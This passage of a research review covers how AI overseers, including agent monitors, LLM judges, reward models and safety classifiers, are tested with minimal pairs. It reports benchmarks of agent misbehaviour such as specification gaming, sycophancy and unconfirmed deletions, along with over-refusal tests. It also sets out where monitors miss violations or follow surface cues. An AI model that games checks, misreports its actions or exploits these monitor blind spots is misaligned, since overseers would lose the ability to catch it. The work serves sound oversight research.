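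A list like this contains only what its writers thought of, and Gardner and colleagues don't expect even experts to find every gap. They add that a contrast set can show a model failing near a given text but can't confirm that it succeeds there, because nobody can label all the texts nearby. Mined pairs can't confirm that a model succeeds either.

Edits also leave traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time. This did no harm in their data because half the revisions made negative reviews positive and half did the reverse, so whether a review had been edited did not predict its label. If every revision had made a negative review positive, the same detector could have labelled 77.3% of the reviews correctly without using the opinions in them, for a net score of about 55%. A tester should therefore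 turn violations into acceptable reports as often as the reverse. Shorter texts may be safer, since BERT could hardly tell edited items from originals when they were single sentences from an inference dataset.

### Pairs edited by programs

Gardner and colleagues were sceptical of automatic edits that flip a label, because making them usually requires a model that can already do the task. Newer methods make small, specific changes and then check the result.

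The program that Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, describe edits a graph of a sentence's meaning:

1. A parser turns "The snake bites the tiger" into a graph that links the act of biting to the biter and the bitten.
2. A rule changes the graph, for example by swapping the two animals.
3. A generator turns the new graph into a sentence, "The tiger bites the snake".
4. A separate model compares the two sentences, and the program keeps the pair only if this model is more than 90% confident that they contradict each other.

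There are five rules: negate something, swap two roles, delete a detail, replace a word with its opposite, and replace a word with a more general one. Two annotators each checked 200 of the resulting pairs and found a change of meaning in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences. The new sentence was less fluent than the original in 34% to 45% of cases and more fluent in 18% to 36%, so awkward wording could reveal which sentence was edited.

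For testing an overseer, a change of meaning isn't enough. The table applies the five rules by hand to the backup report:

| Rule | Edited report | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | I deleted the backup after the user confirmed | acceptable |
| Negate | I did not delete the backup after the user confirmed | acceptable |
| Swap roles | The user deleted the backup after I confirmed | acceptable |
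| Delete a detail | I deleted the backup | undecidable |
| More general word | I deleted the file after the user confirmed | acceptable |
| Opposite | I deleted the backup before the user confirmed | violation |

All five edits change the meaning, but only one produces a flip pair. A program that generates pairs for an overseer therefore has to check each edit against the policy the overseer enforces.

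The contradiction check also skews the mix of edits. Negations and opposites make up two thirds of the pairs, and deleted details and more general words make up less than a fifth, probably because removing information from a sentence seldom contradicts it. Li and colleagues built the pairs to test text encoders, whose error rates varied widely by kind of edit. The rate was 31% for opposites and 9% for more general words. The overall error rate is about 25% with the program's mix, but would be 20% with equal numbers of each kind.

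Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, generated pairs for overseers directly, though with images instead of text. They started with unsafe images and a written reason why each one broke a policy. GPT-4o wrote an instruction to remove the offending feature, and an image-editing model made four attempts at the edit. GPT-4o then answered about five yes/no questions on each result, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. The questions were about concrete details, such as whether a flag still looked the same, and not about whether the image was safe, because the pairs are meant to expose weaknesses in judging safety.

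This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by eye, so about 22% survived, leaving 1,510 pairs. Eight vision-language models used as safety classifiers were all less accurate on these images than on LlavaGuard, the collection that supplied the unsafe images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.1%. The average drop across the eight models was 3.3 points, though Helbling and colleagues describe it as about 5%. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

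Every edit in this set makes an unsafe image safe, so the edited image is always the safe one, just as the newer function in PrimeVul is always the benign one. The team found that editing in this direction gave more realistic results, since an unsafe image often has only one thing wrong with it. The models had not trained on these pairs, so they had no obvious way to learn this cue, but a classifier trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest could learn it easily.

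Helbling and colleagues also built something close to mined pairs by matching LlavaGuard images with the most similar image of the opposite label, using the image encoder inside LLaVA 1.5, one of the eight models. These pairs were less similar on average than the edited pairs. LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on pairs that its encoder placed close together, but its overall accuracy barely differed between the two collections (67.3% and 67.1%), so similarity alone does not explain how hard the edited images are.

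### When generated texts are too easy

Some violations are too rare to mine. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) developed a safety filter for questions patients ask a cancer centre. They found only 28 queries that described a medical emergency and two that expressed suicidal intent among almost 80,000 distinct queries in the centre's search logs. They therefore had a language model rewrite ordinary queries as urgent ones, keeping the length and style. A model from another company graded the rewrites without being shown the intended grade, and its grade matched the intended one for 90% to 94% of them.

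Their test set contained 90 real queries and 110 generated ones. Two oncologists graded the queries, and so did two open models from OpenAI. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the oncologists and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on the generated queries and 0.64 to 0.89 on the real ones. Testing only on generated queries would have overstated how well these overseers grade real ones.

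Several things may have made the generated queries easier. Another OpenAI model wrote them, and a smaller OpenAI model had confirmed that each one clearly deserved its grade. Many were also extreme cases, and this agreement score tends to rise when the grades are widely spread. But the queries weren't easier for every overseer. When grading medical urgency, the team's filter, a simple calculation on embeddings, scored 0.63 on generated queries and 0.65 on real ones.

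Pairs from a second source can also show that a method works only on pairs from the first, as they did with Frias's repaired instruction checker. This is reason enough to use more than one writer or generator.

### Training on pairs and predicting behaviour in use

Researchers have mostly used counterfactual pairs to train models, with mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues found that adding revised film reviews helped BERT with other kinds of review. It classified 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of ordinary film reviews. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that models trained with edited data for inference between sentences generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes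 less robust on difficult examples. A follow-up, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), also casts doubt on the benefit.

One plausible reason is that the edits are narrow. If the workers mostly change adjectives, a model learns that adjectives matter but may learn little about the many other ways to express an opinion.

A disappointing training result is only indirect evidence about how well pairs work as tests. Training pairs have to teach something that carries over to other texts, while test pairs only have to reveal a real weakness when a monitor fails them. Training on a hundred before/after pairs may teach a monitor nothing about unauthorised purchases, but if the monitor fails those pairs, the company knows not to rely on it for the order of events. The training results do suggest that a good score on a narrow set of edits shows less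 than it seems to.

A model's score on minimal pairs may not predict its behaviour in use, as Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) show for machine translation in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. A contrastive test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two ready-made sentences, but in use the model writes its own sentences and may never produce anything like either. Vamvas and Sennrich found that such tests can give false positives, where a model appears to have a tendency that it doesn't show in practice. They argue that a result can be trusted only if the tester already had a good reason to expect the behaviour and the test sentences are as close as possible to those in actual use. They therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text instead of human translations.

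An overseer reads texts written by others both in the test and in use, so the gap should be smaller than for a translation model. But the advice about machine-generated text still applies, because overseers mostly read the output of other models. Pairs mined from agent logs already consist of such output, whereas a person inventing a pair from scratch may write a confession, such as "I deleted the backup before the user confirmed", that is far more explicit than anything a real agent would write. Editing a real report is a reasonable compromise because it keeps most of the agent's wording.

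### Hand-made and mined items for the same queries

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of pairs tests models that score how well an image fits a caption, so it is indirect evidence about overseers. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) uses two benchmarks with hand-made wrong answers. In SVO-Probes, each caption has a matching image and a wrong image that differs in the subject, verb or object. In SugarCrepe, each image has a right caption and a wrong one with a single change.

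For each benchmark, the researchers picked 100 captions and 100 images as queries. Six models searched the whole collection for each query and returned their ten best matches. People judged the SVO-Probes results and OpenAI's o3 judged the SugarCrepe results, and the matches judged wrong became mined items. They then measured how often each model scored the best right answer above a wrong one, changing only the source of the wrong answers. The table gives averages over the six models.

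| Source of the wrong answers | SVO-Probes, caption queries | SVO-Probes, image queries | SugarCrepe, image queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Hand-made | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| Mined by other models only | 81% | 84% | 99% |
| Mined by the model itself | 32% | 35% | 77% |
| All mined items | 71% | 73% | 93% |

On SVO-Probes, items mined by other models were harder than hand-made ones for every model and in both directions. (In the paper's abstract, the figures are 77% for mined items and 85% for hand-made ones, lower than these averages but about the same distance apart.) For the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle", all six models preferred the right image to the hand-made wrong one, which showed a different object, but five preferred a wrong image found by the search to the right one. Ten mined items lowered the models' success as much as roughly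 200 to 430 random ones.

On SugarCrepe, by contrast, hand-made captions were harder than those mined by other models. One possible reason is that SugarCrepe's makers had removed wrong captions that a model could reject without seeing the image. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the number of right answers per query and who judged the results, so Beňová and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Two benchmarks are too few to support a general rule about which kind of pair is harder.

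A mined image isn't necessarily a minimal change either. The search returns images that a model scores as close to the query, and each can differ from the right image in several ways.

### Why mined items are hardest for the model that mined them

The very low scores on self-mined items come from how the researchers selected them. Suppose a model ranks the right image fourth for a caption, and the other nine images in its top ten are wrong. It prefers the right image to six of those nine, so it scores 67%. If it ranks the right image 11th or lower, every image in its top ten is wrong and ranks above the right one, so it scores 0%. The test repeats the ranking used to choose the items, and Beňová and colleagues call this condition circular.

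Items mined only by other models have the opposite bias. The model left these items out of its own top ten, so the right answer automatically beats all of them if it is in that top ten. On SVO-Probes, the right answer was missing from the top ten for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and the direction. On those queries, models preferred the right answer to hand-made items 79% to 91% of the time and to items mined by other models 63% to 74% of the time. The gap between hand-made and mined items is wider on these queries than in the table.

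The same thing happens if a tester selects pairs by looking for an overseer's mistakes. Suppose monitors A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 pairs, and both fail the same 80. If the tester keeps only the 200 pairs that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing for this reason. They allow an editor to try a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena deserve attention, but not to watch its answers while writing the test.

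The embedding search for near-duplicates doesn't use the overseer's verdicts, so it avoids the obvious form of this problem. A subtler form remains if the overseer is built on the search encoder or a close relative. The search finds pairs that the encoder barely distinguishes, and the overseer may have trouble with the same pairs, as LLaVA 1.5 did with similar images. To compare several overseers fairly, a tester should mine with an unrelated encoder, or with several encoders, and report scores separately for each encoder's pairs.

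### What the search results needed before they were usable

The main difficulty in using retrieved items was deciding which ones were wrong. Between 47% and 70% of the results in each model's SVO-Probes lists were right, but the benchmark's labels recorded only a few right answers per query. The top result was right for 6% to 21% of queries according to those labels, but for 54% to 90% according to human judges. Without the judges, many items treated as wrong answers would have been right answers that nobody had labelled, as in the search data that Qu and colleagues examined.

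Beňová and colleagues checked whether remaining errors could explain why mined items were harder. For image queries, they kept only the mined items that all three annotators had rejected, and the hand-made items were still 4 to 8 points easier. The difference was statistically clear for four of the six models. Using o3 to judge 6,554 pairs from the SugarCrepe collection cost only about $6. But in a sample that one of the researchers also labelled, o3 missed a third of the right answers, so some of SugarCrepe's mined items may be right answers too.

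They also tested whether a model that rejects all the hand-made wrong answers for a query is more likely to get the top result right in an actual search. They found no association for any model. Depending on the model, the top result was right for 52% to 91% of the queries on which it passed the hand-made test, and for 53% to 86% of those on which it failed. The comparison was weak, since each model failed on only 14 to 35 queries, but the result fits Vamvas and Sennrich's warning.

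Finally, they had models give yes/no verdicts, a task closer to an overseer's. The matching component of BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, was right on 63% of the balanced hand-made SVO-Probes pairs. On the search results, it answered "no match" for 77–87% of the items that people had judged to be correct. A single accuracy figure on the hand-made pairs did not show this bias, which is another reason to report all four outcomes of a pair.

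### Hand-curated and mined pairs of code

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested their seven online models on 33 hand-curated pairs of code and on pairs from five mined sets, with the same prompt and the same rules for reading the verdict. The hand-curated pairs came from SecLLMHolmes, a collection of 228 code scenarios. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) built the collection in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* and reported that eight leading models of the time gave inconsistent answers and faulty reasoning.

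| Set | Number of pairs | Lowest pair-correct | Highest | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecLLMHolmes (hand-curated) | 33 | 6% | 24% | 12% |
| PrimeVul | 200 | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 200 | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| PairVul | 200 | 6% | 19% | 15% |
| JitVul | 200 | 9% | 23% | 14% |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled set | 1,000 | 8% | 25% | 16% |

The models do not do much better on hand-curated pairs than on mined code pairs. They should if wrong labels were the main reason for their low scores on the mined pairs. This is mild evidence that the models have real trouble with such pairs, but 33 hand-curated pairs is a small sample. The top score of 24% is eight pairs (95% interval about 13% to 41%), and the bottom score of 6% is two pairs (about 2% to 20%). The hand-curated pairs, some of which are synthetic, may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to labels.

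### Using more than one kind of pair

The methods can be combined. *CORE* (2022) does this for training data by retrieving texts and then editing. According to the paper, the results contain more errors than data made under human supervision. For an overseer test, a tester could search the logs for a real violation that resembles an acceptable report, then edit the acceptable report to include the same violation. The wording of the violation would then come from an agent rather than the tester, and the two versions of the report would otherwise be identical.

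Another option is to use edited texts and natural ones side by side. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation*, designed such an audit for programs that score descriptions of what people are doing in images. Each of 600 descriptions gets a rewording that should keep its credit and an altered version that should lose it. If the original is "riding a bicycle", "cycling" should get full credit and "repairing a bicycle" none. With $q^0$, $q^+$ and $q^-$ as the credit for the original, the rewording and the altered version, the audit measures

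$$\Delta_+ = \text{average of } (q^+ - q^0), \qquad \Delta_- = \text{average of } (q^0 - q^-).$$

A good scoring program has a $\Delta_+$ near zero and a large $\Delta_-$. This extends same-verdict pairs and flip pairs to overseers that give graded scores. Because the edited versions might not resemble real errors, two annotators also judge 600 descriptions from real systems, without knowing how any program scored them. Hossain and colleagues have published the design but no results from either part of the audit.

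| | Edited by people | Edited by programs | Mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label certainty | High if other people check the edits. Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 2% of the revised reviews and 9% of the sentence pairs. | Depends on the check. A new meaning does not guarantee a new verdict. | Low until someone reads the pairs, because a search for different labels also collects labelling errors. |
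| Realism | One side is real, and the other is real except for the edit. | As for human edits, but the new side may be awkward or too clear-cut. | Both sides are real. |
| Coverage | Whatever the writers think of, including rare harms. | Whatever the rules or prompts allow, minus what the checks remove. | Only changes that already exist in the archive as small differences. |
| Cues | The shared text carries the same cues on both sides, but edits leave traces. | As for human edits, with a serious risk if all the edits go in one direction. | Length, author, date and source can all differ. Pairs from a recorded link differ in fewer ways. |
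| Cost | One to three minutes per edit for most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets. Kaushik and colleagues spent about 94 cents per edited text they kept. | Cheap per attempt, but most attempts may fail. The image pairs took three days on four graphics cards, plus a manual check. | The search costs little. Most of the expense is in checking labels. |

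## What pair tests have found in judges, reward models and monitors

Nobody appears to have tested an overseer on near-duplicates mined by embedding, but researchers have tested overseers on several other kinds of pair. The main evidence for monitors comes from AutoMonitor-Bench, in which Yang and colleagues ran 22 monitors on 1,505 misbehaving outputs, each paired with a benign output for the same request.

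### Misbehaving and benign outputs for the same request

The team made the pairs differently for each category of misbehaviour:

- **Safety and permission violations (586 pairs).** These come from existing data. For harmful questions from HH-RLHF, the answer that people preferred counts as benign and the rejected one as misbehaviour. For code, a synthetic collection supplied a secure and an insecure program for each task.
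- **Sycophancy and bias (481 pairs).** The team put questions with known answers to a model, with and without a misleading hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D". They kept a question only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.
- **Specification gaming (438 pairs).** Here a model exploits a loophole to look successful. The team added a temptation to an ordinary task, such as a note that the system trusts the model's own report of whether its tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree that a response gamed the task, and the team kept only tasks that also had a clearly benign response.

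Both sides of a pair share a request, so the topic can't explain a changed verdict, but little else is held constant. In the HH-RLHF pairs, people may have rejected the worse of two harmless answers or preferred the milder of two harmful ones, so some pairs may not be flip pairs. In the sycophancy pairs, the misbehaving side always ends in a wrong answer, so a monitor could solve the problem itself and flag every mistake without noticing that a hint had swayed the model. The gaming responses come from three families of models, so the two sides may also differ in style. Yang and colleagues don't report testing how well surface cues alone could distinguish the two sides.

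They report a miss rate $m$ (the share of misbehaving outputs that the monitor clears) and a false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of benign outputs that it flags). These don't show how often a monitor judged both sides of a pair correctly, because the same misses and false alarms can fall on the same pairs or on different ones. They do set limits, however. The net score is $1 - m - f$, and pair-correct is the net score plus the unknown share of reversed pairs. That share can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so when the rates add up to less than one,

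$$1 - m - f \;\le\; \text{pair-correct} \;\le\; 1 - \max(m, f).$$

The table gives the miss rate and false-alarm rate for four monitors that only had to say whether misbehaviour had occurred. The possible range for pair-correct is in brackets, and its lower end is the net score.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% (22–51%) | 29%, 25% (46–71%) | 18%, 50% (32–50%) |
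| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% (52–53%) | 33%, 21% (46–67%) | 10%, 65% (25–35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40% (54–60%) | 24%, 18% (58–76%) | 21%, 55% (24–45%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% (34–48%) | 49%, 14% (37–51%) | 38%, 47% (15–53%) |

DeepSeek-V3 misses almost no safety violations, but it judges both outputs correctly in only about half the pairs because it also flags nearly half the benign outputs. Although the monitors miss many sycophantic outputs, as Yang and colleagues stress, three of the four get their highest net score on sycophancy because they raise few false alarms there. The wrong answers may be part of the reason.

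All four are cheap models that are now well behind the frontier. Across all 22 monitors, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Changing the prompt often produced the same tradeoff. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote evidence for its verdicts, it missed 1% of the safety violations instead of 6%, but its false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. Its net score fell from 54% to 33%, although a test containing only violations would have shown an improvement.

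The same study contains a good example of a monitor that learned one kind of difference. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to recognise insecure code, then tested it on new examples from every category:

| Test set | Net score before training | Net score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | 12% | 97% |
| Safety violations, questions | 32% | 34% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 41% | 41% |
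| Sycophancy, reasoning | 32% | 31% |
| Specification gaming, code | 16% | 8% |
| Specification gaming, questions | 56% | 53% |

The result in the top row supports only the claim that the monitor can separate the secure and insecure programs in this kind of synthetic data. A company that saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the monitor understood misbehaviour in code. On code that games its specification, the miss rate rose from 49% to 86% after training, which Yang and colleagues describe as a sharp loss of performance. But false alarms fell from 35% to 6%, so most of the change came from the monitor flagging fewer programs of both kinds. It could barely tell the two sides of the pairs apart before or after training.

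### Changing the meaning while the style stays fixed

Tests of reward models have been more careful about style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected right and wrong answers to the same prompts, mostly from a single model, GPT-4o. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong.

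One of their examples is close to a true minimal pair. The right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which is the correct order but too small a margin to matter. It scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Liu and colleagues wrote every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the styles match, so the two answers differ mainly in meaning. The right answer has the more elaborate style in another three, and the wrong answer has it in the remaining three.

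| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. When both answers had the same style, these models from 2024 were only moderately good at finding the right one, and their scores differed by seven points. The gaps were far larger when the styles differed. Skywork beat SOLAR by 31 points when the right answers were more elaborate, but lost by 23 when the wrong answers were. Mined pairs in which violations tend to be longer could therefore reverse the ranking of two overseers.

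The same-style column is the fairest measure of sensitivity to meaning, but its pairs can still differ in other ways. In the factual set, detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351. In maths and code, the two answers are separate attempts that can differ throughout, so a correct ranking doesn't show which difference the reward model used. Still, Chen and colleagues found that surface features predicted RM-Bench's labels less well than those of the other benchmarks they checked, and they recommend copying its design. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to try to remove the advantage of long ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this turned brevity into a cue, and always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs.

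In Chen and colleagues' own test, sensitivity depended strongly on the type of edit. Seven judges graded scientific claims before and after an edit that made the claim overreach. To make the judges comparable, the team converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the same-verdict pairs.

| Edit | Average share of verdicts that changed |
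|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a standing fact | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes of format, register or order | 2.9% to 8.4% |

Every type of edit changed more verdicts than the harmless changes did, so the judges were responding to meaning to some extent. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim sound more certain. All seven judges showed this gap, although for one it was almost zero. Length is unlikely to explain it, because both groups of edits typically changed the length by about 5%. The judges also varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56% of the overreaching edits, while Llama 4 Scout did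 so on 9%.

A single score for "sensitivity to meaning" would hide most of this variation. A high similarity threshold tends to select weakened obligations. If judges handle these as badly as they handle removed hedges, a mined test would make them look less sensitive than a test made up of wider claims would.

Some tests give much higher scores. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) examines a reward learned through a game modelled on the Turing test. For each of four kinds of task, a fixed rule made a small edit to 100 correct responses, such as changing the final number in a maths answer or replacing `==` with `!=` in a program. An automatic checker confirmed that the result was wrong. Adding a harmless prefix to both the correct and the edited response gave four versions of each, much like Frias's two-by-two design. The correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100%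 of comparisons, and making the answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding the prefix did.

The labels are unusually reliable, and the prefix shows that the reward doesn't fall after just any edit. But the edit that makes a response wrong also makes it inconsistent. If a maths answer shows its working and then ends in a different number, a reward model can detect the mismatch without knowing the solution. The result is therefore better evidence that the model detects these corruptions than that it recognises correct answers. Wrong answers with wrong but consistent working would be a harder test.

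### Changing the style while the meaning stays fixed

The opposite kind of test makes changes that should make no difference to the result. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and alters the inputs in 28 ways. Some alterations follow a template, such as adding quotation marks or extra spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and text passed through speech recognition. A third group targets maths, code or safety.

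Wu and colleagues usually altered both answers and checked whether the reward model still ranked the better one higher. They compared rankings rather than rewards because an alteration can slightly lower an answer's quality. For example, quotation marks around an answer may justify a lower reward, but if both answers have them, their ranking shouldn't change.

All ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy. In RewardBench, the right answers to maths problems all put the result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answers all put it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The correct ranking had therefore depended on the format for at least 22% of the pairs, which the original score could not show. A model that used only the format would have dropped close to zero, so this one was also responding to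 something in the answers themselves, which the original score could not show either.

Ordinary rewording lowered scores by less than the average drop. For a reward model that the team trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered scores by about 5 to 7 points on three of the four parts of the benchmark and by 12 on the safety part. The other alterations lowered scores by 9 to 22 points on average. Some of these were designed to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one.

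The weakness of this test is that some alterations may have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues required some altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, but this is a weak safeguard, as Frias's audit of a similar check showed. One of the alterations deletes a random word, which will sometimes be "not". The team checked only small samples of the paraphrases by hand. A panel of language models might not have been enough either, since the panel in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* flagged far fewer English grammar pairs than had bad labels.

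Chen and colleagues had the same problem with edits meant to be harmless. Their generator padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. Most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67% of a batch of 46 padded sentences. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about the padding, so the team dropped the padded sentences from the results. Their high consistency score therefore covers changes of format, register and word order, but not length.

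Training can make a reward model's scores steadier when answers are reworded. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the part of RewardBench with the subtlest conversations, altering the test examples lowered this model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the standard model. Its lower starting accuracy, 66.4% instead of 70.6%, accounts for some of the smaller drop. After the alterations, it scored 3.6 points higher than the standard model on that part but 2.2 points lower on the safety part. Measuring only steadiness would not have revealed the lower safety score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same alterations to compare other training methods.

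Pair tests can also vary the request to the overseer. *JudgeSense* keeps each item identical and rewords the instruction. An earlier version, since withdrawn, always placed the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose "A" would have looked perfect. A judge that often contradicts itself on identical requests can also look less sensitive to rewording than a more reliable judge, because its agreement is already low and has little room to fall. The study therefore doesn't interpret the effect of rewording for a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

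### Retrieved and hand-made items for the same judges

No published study appears to cleanly compare similarity-mined and hand-written pairs on the same overseer. The closest is *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers built to test whether judges prefer the answer that follows the instruction.

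For 134 of the pairs, they used embeddings to find a second instruction similar to the first, but below a similarity threshold so that the two would need different answers. The right answer was a weak model's response to the first instruction, and the wrong answer was a stronger model's or a person's response to the second. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96". The wrong answer explains the general formula in two fluent sentences, because it was written for an instruction that asked for the method.

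The team wrote another 46 pairs by hand. In a third group of 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. The table gives the share of pairs on which each overseer preferred the right answer, averaged over both orders of the answers for the judges.

| Overseer | Retrieved by embedding | Instruction by GPT-4 | Hand-made | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 64.2% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 93.5% |
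| GPT-4, best prompt | 85.4% | 89.7% | 83.7% | 96.0% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 17.9% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 79.0% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 38.1% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 70.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI labels | 17.9% | 20.7% | 26.1% | 68.0% |

The retrieved pairs are harder than the hand-made ones for three of the five overseers and slightly easier for the other two. GPT-4's 11-point gap under the plain prompt could easily be chance, because there are only 46 hand-made pairs. ChatGPT's larger gap is less likely to be chance, but the selection process may explain it. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidates when most verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges were correct, so the remaining pairs are hard for ChatGPT by design.

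The retrieved pairs also differ from the mined pairs in this report. The search matched instructions, so the two answers can be as different as a number and a paragraph. Most importantly, the wrong answer in a retrieved pair usually has the more polished style, which would not happen in an ordinary search of labelled outputs. Zeng and colleagues then read every pair and repaired many by hand. In the cube example, they corrected the weak model's answer from "144" to "96".

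A judge that picked answers at random would be right about half the time. The reward models scored far below 50% on the difficult pairs, so something consistently made them favor the wrong answer, probably its fuller and more polished writing. Disputed labels can't explain scores this low, because two expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

### Similar requests, one safe and one unsafe

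The best-known safety pairs are made of requests rather than answers. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The safe prompts identify chat models that refuse too readily, and the unsafe ones identify models that would answer anything.

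The same prompts can test a safety classifier. One that flags the word "kill" will flag both sides of that pair and fail. But a classifier that flags "kill" only when "person" follows will pass, even if it can't recognize other dangers. In the suite, the unsafe prompts serve mainly as a check on the results from the safe ones and aren't presented as a full test of safety. Each prompt is a single English sentence, so the pairs can't show whether a classifier would detect a harmful request in a long conversation.

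Liu and colleagues used prompts from this suite in RM-Bench, together with harmful prompts from other collections. Each prompt has one answer that helps and one that refuses. Helping is right for the 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, and refusing is right for the 284 harmful ones. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score at most about 64%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7%, so it must have taken the request into account as well as the answer.

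That is better evidence than a high score on harmful prompts alone, but it doesn't show that the reward model can detect small differences in meaning. A refusal and a helpful answer differ from the first words, and the two kinds of answer came from different models: GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers. The same reward model scored only 54.5% on code, where the two answers may differ by one small mistake.

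### Why a failure is worth more than a pass

None of these tests proves that an overseer tracks meaning in general, but they can still be very useful because a failure on a clean pair rules out more than a pass does. A monitor can pass the original pair of backup reports just by flagging the word "before". But if it clears both reports every time, it isn't using the order of events to reach its verdict on that pair, even if it is highly accurate elsewhere.

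A monitor's failures on pair tests support firmer conclusions than its passes. Suppose a monitor fails 12 of 60 independent pairs about the order of events. Its failure rate on such pairs is then probably between 12% and 32%, which is enough reason not to let it approve deletions alone. If it passes all 60, its failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and the test doesn't measure how it handles purchases, permissions or reports that omit a step.

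A failure counts against the overseer only if the labels are right, the result is stable and the overseer has been told what to check. The last condition can matter a lot. When Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules to GPT-4's prompt, including one to put following the instruction first, its score on the retrieved pairs rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. Many of the original failures therefore came from the prompt rather than from an inability to detect the difference. They were still real failures, since people would have used the judge with the original prompt, and the test led to a simple fix.

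Some evidence also suggests that reward models with higher scores on such pairs train better language models. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of four reward models with the performance of language models trained on their rewards. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so a company should also compare its monitor's pair scores with the incidents the monitor catches and misses in use.
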